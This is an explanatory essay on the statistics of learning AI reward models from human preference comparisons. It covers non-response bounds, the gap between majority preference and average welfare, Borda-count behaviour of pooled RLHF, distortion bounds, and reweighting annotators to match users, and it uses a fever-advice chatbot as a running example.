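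### Are such wide bounds useful?

Statisticians considered bounds of this kind long before Manski. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed the statistics in Alfred Kinsey's report on male sexual behaviour. They suggested calculating the largest error that non-response could cause if nothing were known about why people didn't answer. Manski recounts that Cochran later played the idea down, and by 1977 thought the resulting values too large to be useful. Manski returned to the problem in a 1989 paper. In its example, which Molinari retells, researchers interview homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later. The researchers can find only some of these people again, and whether someone can be found may well depend on whether they have a home.

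Cochran's objection still has many supporters. Some researchers think an empirical study is useful only if it produces a single number, and some consider assumption-free analysis nihilistic. Their objection is reasonable in the fever case, because no developer can choose between two answers using an interval from 1.4 to 99.4 per cent. The ends of the interval are also hard to believe. At the lower end, 70 per cent of raters prefer *a* and no silent user does. Election polls give some reason to dismiss such extremes. Their errors are often larger than the stated margins, but national polls with response rates of 1 or 2 per cent do not miss by 49 points.

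Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, agree that it is a mistake to disregard credible information, and they call anyone who does so a "nihilist". They say the label does not apply when researchers understand little about why data are missing. They see the assumption-free bound as a starting point, after which researchers can add assumptions one at a time and see how much each contributes.

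In the fever case, the assumption about silent users supplies 98 per cent of the usual estimate, θ = 0.7. People who chose *a* contribute 0.014, and the other 0.686 comes from silent users, whom the developer assumes to prefer *a* at the same rate as raters. People who disagree about this assumption can still agree on the bound. One developer may think that silent users resemble raters, and another that they are older and more often ill, but both have to accept that at least 0.6 per cent of users prefer *b*.

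Machine-learning researchers have mostly stayed out of this dispute. Dominitz and Manski found that these researchers usually discard incomplete cases, reweight the data or fill the gaps with artificial values, all of which rely on assuming that the missing data resemble the observed data. They found no published machine-learning work that used weaker assumptions and reported a range. Fitting a reward model only to the comparisons people made relies on the same assumption.

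Cochran was right that the bound is too wide to guide a choice at these response rates, but that is no reason for a developer to report the 70 per cent instead. The width accurately measures how much the ratings leave uncertain. Narrowing it requires other evidence about silent users, which pollsters are better placed to get. After an election, they can compare their polls with the result, which includes the votes of people who never answered the phone. A chatbot company has no comparable record of which answer all its users prefer.

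## Do comparisons reveal average welfare even among those who answered?

If every user who asked about a fever had compared the two answers, the company would know θ exactly. It still wouldn't know which answer does users more good on average, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how much the difference matters to them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the company trains on their feedback, the chatbot will mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Even feedback from a perfectly representative pool of students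 would have the same effect if most of them didn't need the grant.

### Bounds on the average gain

Let *d* be the utility one person gets from answer *a* minus the utility they get from answer *b*, and suppose *d* lies between −M and M for everyone. If each person picked the answer that was better for them, we could learn very little about the average of *d* from a choice share of 55 per cent. With M = 4, the average could be anywhere between about −1.8 and 2.2. It would be near −1.8 if the 55 per cent who prefer *a* gain almost nothing from it and the others lose 4, and near 2.2 if the 55 per cent gain 4 and the others lose almost nothing.

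The Bradley–Terry model narrows this range because it ties the strength of a preference to how reliably a person chooses. Someone with *d* = 0.1 picks *a* only 52 per cent of the time, and someone with *d* = 4 picks it 98 per cent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information than perfectly consistent ones, which reveal only the order of the options. The paper adds that this advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

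If everyone had the same *d*, the choice share would be σ(*d*), and the pair (average *d*, choice share) would lie on the logistic curve. In a mixed population, both numbers are averages over people, so the pair is an average of points on the curve. The possible pairs therefore fill the curve's convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around it. To find the possible averages for a share of 55 per cent, we draw a horizontal line at 0.55 and see where it enters and leaves this region.

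The lowest average comes from a population with two kinds of people. Some have *d* = −4. They pull the average down as far as anyone can, and they almost never choose *a*. The others share a positive value *t*, which we choose so that the straight line from the point at −4 just touches the curve at *t*:

σ′(*t*) = (σ(*t*) − σ(−4)) / (*t* + 4)

This gives *t* ≈ 1.54. With a choice share of 55 per cent, the average of *d* is lowest, at about −0.34, when 66 per cent of people are at 1.54 and 34 per cent are at −4. It is highest, at about 1.03, when 46 per cent are at 4 and 54 per cent are at −1.54. Every value in between is also possible, because mixing these two populations in any proportion keeps the choice share at 55 per cent, so the bounds are sharp.

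The standard method would give a utility gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. That is correct if everyone has the same utilities. But the records would be the same if a third of the raters were much worse off with *a* and the average gap were negative.

How large a majority has to be before it settles the sign of the average depends on M:

| Largest possible gap, M | How often someone with that gap picks their preferred answer | Choice share needed to show that *a* is better on average |
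|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 52.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 70.6% |
| 16 | Practically always | 80.2% |

In the fever example, 70 per cent of raters prefer *a*. If no gap is larger than 4, the average gain from *a* is between 0.69 and 2.06, so *a* is the better answer for the raters as a group. If gaps can reach 8, the average could be anywhere from −0.07 to 4.60. We can hardly tell from the ratings which limit is right, because people with a gap of 4 and people with a gap of 8 both choose their preferred answer nearly every time. For a patient with a heart condition, the gap might be far larger than 8.

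The same problem arises with curves other than the logistic. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how voting theory applies to AI training, explains that choice shares can reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility only if the probability of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with its advantage in utility. Averaging the choices would then also average the utilities. With any curve, two populations can produce the same choice shares but have different average utilities, even for one prompt and two answers, so collecting single comparisons from more people doesn't help.

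### Adding the silent users

Let L and U be the lowest and highest possible average gains among respondents. The earlier bound on the average gain among all users runs from pL − (1 − p)M to pU + (1 − p)M. With p = 0.02, M = 4 and a choice share of 55 per cent, the bound runs from −3.93 to 3.94 on a scale from −4 to 4. Only about 0.03 of this width comes from not knowing how strongly respondents feel.

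The strength of preferences matters more once a developer has accounted for silent users in some other way. If we assume that silent users have exactly the same utilities as respondents, the range for average welfare is the same for all users as for respondents, −0.34 to 1.03, so the average could still be negative or positive.

The difference between majority preference and average utility also matters when most users respond. If 90 per cent of respondents prefer *a*, a response rate of 56 per cent is enough to establish that most users prefer it, but with M = 4 the rate must exceed 64.5 per cent to establish that *a* is better on average. If 70 per cent of respondents prefer *a*, the corresponding rates are 71 and 85 per cent. If 55 per cent prefer *a*, no response rate can establish that it is better on average.

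### What pooled reward learning returns

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when developers fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons, its scores rank responses by their *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from those offered for comparison.

The proof starts from the best possible fit, where a small change in one response's score can't improve the fit. This happens only if the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual win rate, which is the Borda count. Since raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, responses with higher Borda counts must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry found it independently.

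Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda counts and average utilities give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average utility follow the same distribution for every response, are independent across responses, and satisfy a mild technical condition. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because information about the grant divides users far more than most other advice would.

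An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows how a mediocre response can win. Three equally large groups rate summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary gets the highest score even though it has the lowest average utility. Groups A and C each prefer it to the short summary by 1 unit of utility, and group B prefers the short summary by 3, so under Bradley–Terry the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons between the two. It beats the long summary by the same margin.

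Borda counts also depend on which responses the developers offered, although users' welfare does not. Shirali and colleagues tested this with 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the utility of each option for groups of respondents, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. The utilities are model estimates, so these figures measure the method's sensitivity on realistic inputs, not how often real chatbots go wrong.

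Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same distortion in terms of people rather than responses. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the differences in features between compared responses are normally distributed. Pooled training then recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who is indifferent between two answers has a choice variance of 0.25, while someone with a utility gap of 4 has a variance of 0.018, so people with stronger preferences get less weight. In one of their examples, 70 per cent of users gain 1 from an option and 30 per cent lose a larger amount. If that loss is 4, the average effect is −0.5, but 52 per cent of choices still favour the option. The share stays above 51 per cent however large the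 loss becomes.

Underweighting strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who aims to maximize average utility accepts this risk, because a few people with very large stakes can outweigh everyone else.

These results assume that each response's score can be adjusted independently. Real reward models calculate all scores from the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that training can then fail even when raters agree completely. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, every rater can prefer one response while the trained model gives the other a higher score.

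### How much welfare can this cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's *distortion* is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. In the paper's model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(β × the difference in utility), so β plays the same role as M above.

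With one comparison per user, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 4 this is about 2.07, so even with unlimited raters, every method has some population in which it achieves less than half of the possible average utility. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about β for large β and grows no faster than β². When the policy has to stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper limit. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

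An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the requirement to stay close. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, instead of giving each answer a score. If no answer beats all the others, the policy may mix several of them.

A large ratio doesn't always mean a large loss. Take β = 4, and suppose that 2 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer *b* and nothing from *a*, while the other 98 per cent get 0.01 from *a* and nothing from *b*. About 50.02 per cent of comparisons favour *a*, so RLHF without a penalty gives *a* to everyone. Average utility is then 0.0098 instead of 0.02. The ratio is slightly above 2, but the loss is only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The convex hull also limits the absolute loss. With two answers and β = 4,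 choosing the majority's answer can lower average utility by at most about 0.17. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on what 0 and 1 stand for. If 0 is a preventable death, an average loss of 0.01 is very serious.

### Learning more about each rater

Since the trouble comes from having one anonymous comparison per person, an obvious remedy is to ask the same person repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how much repetition is enough. If P is the probability that a particular person chooses *a*, their utility gap under Bradley–Terry is

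*d* = ln(P/(1 − P)) = Σ [P^k − (1 − P)^k]/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

P^k is the probability that this person would choose *a* k times in a row, so we need k answers from the same person to estimate the k-th term. One answer gives only the first term. With an estimator built on this series, the average estimate for someone whose true gap is 1 is 0.46 from one comparison and 0.99 from ten. For someone whose true gap is 4, the averages are 0.96 and about 2.7. Single comparisons therefore make the second person's preference look only about twice as strong as the first's, when it is four times as strong.

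Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect, and that no method can improve on this rate. Existing data contain too few repetitions. In January 2024 Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person, and most of those votes would have concerned different questions. The theory also requires each person's repeated answers to be independent. Someone who sees the same two fever answers ten times will probably remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make a mild preference look very strong.

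Shirali and colleagues study what developers could learn from less repetition. Developers who know that the same person gave two labels can estimate how much utility gaps vary between people and approximately correct the training objective. To recover the average exactly, they need a label from every type of user on every comparison. The method then keeps only comparisons on which all types agreed. This works because, under Bradley–Terry, the odds that all types choose *a* rather than all choosing *b* are e raised to the sum of the types' utility gaps.

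In the summaries example, the gaps between the medium and short versions are 1, −3 and 1, which add up to −1. Unanimous verdicts therefore correctly favour the short summary, by 2.7 to 1, although the pooled votes narrowly favour the medium one. But only about 9 per cent of comparisons would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly and recovers the optimum must discard data this way. Developers could avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, but that would take more resources.

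They also tried the method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. The types are known in a simulation, but in the fever case a developer would have to know in advance that heart disease matters and which raters have it.

### Assuming symmetry

Aouad and colleagues keep the anonymous comparisons but assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two answers have equal average utility, preferences for one then balance preferences for the other, and each gets half of the choices. Raising one answer's average utility raises its share above half, so the majority chooses the answer with the higher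 average utility.

The *sign estimator* picks the reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible. Standard training also fits the size of each majority, which can distort the scores of other answers when people differ. For a single pair of answers with freely adjustable scores, both methods favor the majority's choice. The sign estimator helps when one reward function has to cover many prompts and answers.

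The main experiment used 200 simulated people based on long interviews with Americans. For 43,834 pairs of answers, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. The sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average utility from 12 to 8 per cent of pairs, and reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors from 63 to 41 degrees. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. However, the "true" utilities were fitted to a language model's guesses about people, and those guesses may be more alike than the people themselves.

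Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for preferences such as longer or shorter text. It is much less plausible for the fever question, where *a* may seriously harm a few patients and is unlikely to benefit anyone else by as much.

### Three answers at a time

Another option is to show raters more than two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that binary comparisons can't identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many users, if each user gives only a limited number of comparisons. Rankings of three or more responses can, even if incomplete. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for a model with jointly normal utilities. Asking raters for the best of three responses can reveal whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which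 comparisons of two responses can't.

A choice among three answers shows which preferences occur together in the same person, information that is lost when choices between separate pairs are pooled. Raters have to read somewhat more, but this is little work compared with answering the same question dozens of times. The guarantees still depend on a correct model of how utilities and choices are related. They also apply only to the people who answered, and longer tasks could make that group even less typical.

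### Estimating the size of opinion groups

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks the more modest question of what share of people would rank each answer first, assuming that everyone has a fixed ranking. Even this share is only partially identified when there are more than two answers, but comparisons do set an upper limit on it. If 45 per cent of people prefer *b* to *a*, no more than 55 per cent can have *a* as their favourite. In general, the share who rank an answer first can't exceed the lowest share of votes it gets in any pairwise comparison.

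Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer *a* to *b*, 70 per cent prefer *a* to *c*, and 60 per cent prefer *b* to *c*. Then at most 55 per cent rank *a* first, at most 45 per cent *b*, and at most 30 per cent *c*. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so at least 25 per cent rank *a* first. Kim and colleagues propose choosing answers at random in proportion to the upper limits, here *a* 42 per cent of the time, *b* 35 per cent and *c* 23 per cent. The probability of choosing any answer is then at least 77 per cent of the share of people who rank it first.

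This keeps minority preferences represented, but makes the choices less popular overall. In a test with rankings of 20 films, people preferred the standard method's choice to a random film 78 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the most proportional version of the new method. The new method also doesn't account for how much people care. And proportional randomness makes more sense for films than for fever advice, because a patient who needs to see a doctor doesn't benefit when other patients are told to see one.

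### Rewards that no comparison can distinguish

Preference data can't reveal some features of a reward function, even if everyone has the same utilities and gives unlimited answers. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions would produce exactly the same data. They follow Manski's approach of describing such ambiguity rather than assuming it away.

When people compare single answers, only the gaps between scores for the same prompt have meaning. Adding 5 to the utility of every answer about fevers, and nothing to answers about tax, wouldn't change any comparison within either topic. The developers can therefore tell which fever answer is better, but not whether people who ask about fevers are well served overall or would have done better without the chatbot.

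In longer tasks, comparisons may also fail to show which step deserves credit. For example, the chatbot might ask about a patient's age and then give advice. If raters compare only whole conversations, a reward function that credits the question and one that credits the advice can lead to the same choices, as long as both give each conversation the same total. This ambiguity, called potential shaping, doesn't change which policy is best in the same setting, but it matters if someone reads a single step's score as a measure of that step's value.

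Comparisons also don't constrain rewards in situations that raters never reach. If only silent users have conversations of a certain kind, the reward model scores those conversations by generalising from others, and there is no preference data to check the scores against.

### Answers without a settled preference

All of these methods assume that a rater has a preference to report. A standard comparison forces a choice, so people with no opinion have to pick something. If half of the choices favour *a*, everyone may be indifferent, or the population may be split between two groups with strong and opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no statistical method can distinguish lasting disagreement from forced choices by people with no opinion, using anonymous two-way choices alone.

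In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether people scored consistently in two datasets that used a scale from 0 to 100. PRISM, where people scored chatbots' responses, had 683 cases in which the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

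They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the exchanges were identical. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, since the sample contained only inconsistent pairs and the classification required judgment.

Inconsistent raters also changed the overall results. Those in the less consistent half rated requests in PluriHarms as about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, removing them should not have moved the average so far in one direction.

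The raters who remain after filtering aren't necessarily right. People who rate nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent, so filtering could favour strict raters over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that filtering wouldn't simply remove one social group. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Inattention could also explain some of the results, although the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Choosing between two concrete answers may be easier than giving a score out of 100.

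Average welfare is hard to infer from comparisons because Bradley–Terry assumes that inconsistent choices mean little is at stake. That seems right for a reply to "Hello", but a person might waver between the two fever answers because each carries a serious risk, or because a change of wording brought a different risk to mind. The model would estimate a gap near zero in both cases, and the range of −0.34 to 1.03 would no longer be a safe bound on the average.

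## When is it enough to reweight annotators to match users?

Pollsters who hear from too few young voters give each young respondent more weight. A company can do the same with its annotators if it has recorded some of their traits and knows how common those traits are among its users. Without an assumption about silent users, reweighting does not change the bounds on θ. Two assumptions together reduce the bounds to a single number. *Ignorable selection* means that among people with the same recorded traits, giving feedback is unrelated to preference. *Overlap* means that every kind of user appears in the annotator pool.

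### The reweighting formula

Let x stand for a combination of recorded traits, such as age and medical training.

- π(x) is the share of users who have traits x.
- α(x) is the share of the annotator pool with those traits.
- s(x) is the fraction of users with traits x who gave feedback.
- q(x) and q₀(x) are the choice shares among raters and silent users with traits x.

Within each group, the share of all users who prefer *a* is s(x)q(x) + (1 − s(x))q₀(x). Under ignorable selection q₀(x) = q(x), so this reduces to q(x). Averaging over the groups gives

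θ = Σ π(x) · q(x)

Overlap ensures that the pool contains someone from whom to estimate each q(x). Multiplying and dividing by α(x) turns the formula into a rule for individual labels:

θ = Σ α(x) · [π(x)/α(x)] · q(x)

This is an average over the annotator pool that weights each person by π(x)/α(x). Survey statisticians call this *post-stratification*. When the annotators are users, the weight equals p/s(x), so people from a group that responds half as often as average count double.

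If ignorable selection fails, the reweighted estimate is off by Σ π(x)(1 − s(x))(q(x) − q₀(x)). At a response rate of 2 per cent, this error is nearly as large as the average difference between raters and silent users with the same recorded traits. The company can't use its records to check for such a difference.

Reweighting paid annotators who don't use the chatbot requires a slightly different assumption, that they prefer *a* at the same rate as users with the same traits. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption *transportability* and studies the general case, where outcomes are recorded in one population and only traits in another. Its estimate of a policy's average reward combines a model that predicts outcomes from traits with a model that produces the weights, and it is unbiased if either model is correct. This property,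 called double robustness, protects against mistakes in handling the recorded traits, but not against differences between annotators and users that nobody recorded.

### Experts and novices

Suppose people with medical training make up 80 per cent of the annotator pool but 30 per cent of the users who ask about a fever. In the pool, 80 per cent of these experts and 40 per cent of the novices prefer answer *a*, which explains how to manage the fever at home.

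| | Share of pool | Share of users | Prefer *a* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 30% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Novices | 20% | 70% | 40% | 3.5 |

In the annotator pool, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72 per cent prefer *a*. After reweighting, the estimate for users is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. The large majority for *a* came mostly from the high proportion of experts in the pool.

Now suppose that novices who rate answers are more confident than those who don't, and that only 30 per cent of silent novices prefer *a*. If nearly all novices are silent, the true share is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45 per cent, so most users prefer *b*. Reweighting removes 20 of the 27 points of error but still shows a majority for *a*. A drop from 40 to 37 per cent in silent novices' preference for *a* would be enough to reverse the true majority.

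These differences matter more after training than in a survey, because optimising against the reward exaggerates them. With the penalty from the earlier example (τ = 0.2), a chatbot would give answer *a* 99 per cent of the time if trained on the raw pool, 60 per cent if trained on the reweighted labels, and 27 per cent if trained on the true share.

### When some users are missing from the pool

If the pool contained no novices, their weight would be 0.7 divided by zero. We could conclude only that θ lies between 0.24 and 0.94 from the experts' answers, even if ignorable selection held for experts.

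A pool with very few novices satisfies overlap in theory, but the reweighted estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. If 10 of 1,000 annotators are novices, each has a weight of 70, and together they determine 70 per cent of the result. The standard error is then about 11 percentage points. Even with 200 novices, the unequal weights have a design effect of about 2.6, so the 1,000 annotators are about as informative as 390 equally weighted ones.

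The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Recording more traits makes ignorable selection more plausible, since fewer unrecorded differences remain. But ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 kinds of person, and a pool of 1,000 annotators can't include them all. The company then has to merge groups or fit a model that predicts preferences for combinations with few or no annotators.

### Reweighting in training

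*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this correction carries over from survey estimates to a trained model. The method calculates post-stratification weights, scales and rounds them, and copies the labels of under-represented annotators in proportion. In the fever example, the weights 0.375 and 3.5 scale to 1 and about 9.3, so each novice's label would appear nine times. The share for *a* in the enlarged dataset would be 52.3 per cent, with a small discrepancy due to rounding.

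A simulation of PAIR used 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. It assumed a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict annotators. The chance of calling a tweet offensive was 5 to 30 percentage points below the observed rate for lenient annotators and 5 to 30 points above it for strict ones. A representative dataset had six lenient and six strict labels per tweet. An unbalanced dataset left out three of the strict labels for each tweet, and PAIR then copied the three that remained.

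Classifiers trained on the unbalanced labels were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the difference between the two groups. Classifiers trained on the PAIR data did about as well as those trained on representative data. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly differed between the datasets. For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR had no clear benefit across all tweets, though there were signs of one on tweets that annotators disagreed about.

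The simulation drew every strict annotator's label for a tweet from the same probability, whether or not the label ended up in the dataset, so selection was ignorable by construction. Eckman and colleagues showed that copying labels can correct a known imbalance in training data, but not that real annotators resemble the people they stand in for.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by lottery within demographic quotas. The lottery makes the smallest chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, so that nobody is left with almost no chance unnecessarily. They tried two versions. The "Hard Panel" trains only on the people drawn in one lottery, while the "Soft Panel" keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of being drawn. In both, a person's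 weight doesn't depend on how many comparisons they made. Averaged over all possible lotteries, the Hard Panel's training objective is the same as the Soft Panel's.

They applied this to PRISM, with quotas for seven traits of American adults: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The full dataset had 1,394 raters, and the largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145. They then had a language model rank the trained models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well the answers followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up and voted on. The Hard Panel model's answers beat those of the model trained on all raters 61.8 per cent of the time, and the Soft Panel model's answers did so 52.0 per cent of the time.

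Better representation can't easily explain why the Hard Panel did so much better, because the Soft Panel has the same target on average. Repetition might explain it, since every model trained for the same number of steps, which meant about twenty passes through the Hard Panel's smaller dataset and two through the others. Sana and colleagues got the same order when they retrained with fewer steps, which makes repetition a less likely explanation. But they drew only one panel, and another might have done worse. The Soft Panel's 2-point advantage is probably the better guide to what reweighting achieved here, although it measures agreement with written principles as judged by a language model, rather than users' preferences directly.

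Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the United States. Treating the panel as representative of Americans means assuming that a British rater and an American with the same seven traits have the same preferences. The quotas also apply to each trait separately, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of people over 65 without including any women over 65. Matching separate totals gives the correct choice share only if the traits have additive effects on preference, so that being over 65 shifts the share for *a* by the same amount for women and men.

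### Who asks which questions

So far each annotator has judged the same two answers. In practice people often rate answers to questions they wrote themselves, and the kind of person who asks a question may influence which answer wins. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem using causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. Each person has a *potential outcome* for every possible treatment, meaning the choice they would make if they saw that prompt and those responses. The data contain only people's choices for the prompts and responses they saw.

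We can infer average potential outcomes from observed choices under three conditions. *Consistency* requires that a recorded choice is the one the person would make for that comparison. *Unconfoundedness* requires that what people see is unrelated to what they would prefer. *Positivity* requires that every comparison has some chance of appearing.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate a failure of unconfoundedness with medical experts who ask about niche topics and receive, and prefer, answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favor jargon on those topics, so a novice who asked about one would get an answer suited to an expert. Matching the overall number of experts and novices doesn't fix this if nearly all the ratings on niche topics still come from experts. The company has to compare people with the same traits on the same kind of question. Overlap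 then requires that each kind of user has some chance of rating each kind of answer.

No dataset can cover every possible text, so reward models have to generalise from features such as length, tone and accuracy. It is enough for the data to cover the combinations of these features if the features capture everything about the text that affects preference. This is harder when features are strongly correlated, because some combinations are rare. In one experiment, the true reward depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. On test data where these two features were negatively correlated, reward models chose the better response 64.5 per cent of the time if the features had been uncorrelated in training, but 57.8 per cent of the time if their correlation had been 0.9. On new examples that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per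 cent, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the problem.

Another experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some people judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. The two groups wrote very different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models that were given the objective behind each label, then tested how well they predicted, for example, which response to a harmful request a person focused on helpfulness would prefer. When each group had labelled only its own kind of prompt, all the models scored just below 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy improved as the training data included more labels from each group on the other's prompts. A model designed to ignore the type of prompt did better than the standard design, but it couldn't make up for a complete lack of overlap.

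The experiment was easier than the task real developers would face, because the labels for the other group's prompts were synthetic and developers rarely know a rater's objective.

### Results that assume random sampling

Learning theory offers guarantees that a policy chosen from a sample of opinions will suit the population. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves a guarantee of this kind for a collection of yes-or-no issues. Each observation pairs a randomly drawn issue with the opinion of a person drawn at random from the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate policy agrees with the sample to within ε as often as it agrees with the population, provided the number of observations is at least

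(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is. A more flexible set can fit the peculiarities of a small sample, so it needs more data. Halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many observations.

Qiu lists AI alignment as an application, with human evaluators supplying the sample. But the guarantee covers the population the opinions came from, so if the labels come from an annotator pool, it covers people like the annotators. The theorem would apply to users if the company drew raters at random from them and everyone it drew replied. Otherwise, extending the guarantee from the pool to users requires ignorable selection and overlap.

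### What anonymous labels lose

To reweight labels, a company has to know something about who gave them. The fever pool's 72 per cent could come from the mix of experts and novices described above, in which case reweighting gives 52 per cent. It could also come from experts and novices who prefer *a* at the same rate, in which case reweighting changes nothing. If the company has discarded its records of the raters' traits, it can't tell these cases apart.

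*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what is lost through anonymity when each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. If the model is used on the same mix of questions it was trained on, standard pooled training gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each question and gives the answer that annotator chooses. Each person's expected welfare therefore depends on the labels only through the share of choices each answer to a question receives.

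Suppose developers can instead weight each annotator's labels separately on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training can then recover any utility function of the assumed form if, on every question, its utility gap between the two answers lies between the annotators' smallest and largest gaps. These functions include every weighted average of the annotators' utilities. If all annotators must count equally, training can recover at most one such function, and sometimes none. Changing how often each question is asked doesn't add any others.

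Weighting annotators by their group's share of users generally does not recover average utility. Suppose all experts share one set of utilities and all novices share another. Under Bradley–Terry, the experts' choice share of 80 per cent corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39, and the novices' 40 per cent to a gap of −0.41. The average gap among users is 0.3 × 1.39 − 0.7 × 0.41, or about 0.13, but the reweighted share of 52 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.08. To get 0.13, the developers would have to give experts 33 per cent of the weight instead of their 30 per cent share of users. The difference is small here and would be larger if one group had much more at stake.

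The condition on gaps also limits what any weighting can do. If every annotator gets more utility from *a* than from *b*, no set of weights can produce a reward model that favours *b*, even if most silent users would be better off with *b*.

### A test with known answers

Researchers can test ignorable selection most directly in a simulation where they know the truth. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) built one in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* to estimate how often a chatbot's answers satisfy people. They consider thumbs ratings, so "is satisfied" replaces "prefers *a*".

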